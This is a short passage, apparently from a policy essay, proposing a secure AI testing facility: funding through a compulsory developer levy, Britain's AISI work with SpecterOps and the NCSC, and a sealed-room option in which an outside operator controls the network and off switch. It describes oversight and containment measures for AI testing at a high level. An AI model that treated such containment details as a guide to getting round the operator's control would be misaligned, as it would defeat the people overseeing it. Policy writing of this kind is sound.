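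Britain already has part of this arrangement in AISI's work with SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre. The United States would first have to pay for a site. Developers could provide some of the money through a compulsory levy, which would not give them the influence that comes with a voluntary contribution. Based on the Federation's estimates for CAISI+, five companies would each pay between $13 million and $31 million a year.

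A smaller version could start sooner in a sealed room at a developer's own data centre, with an outside operator controlling the network and the off switch. The developer would have to accept that the operator could end its test.
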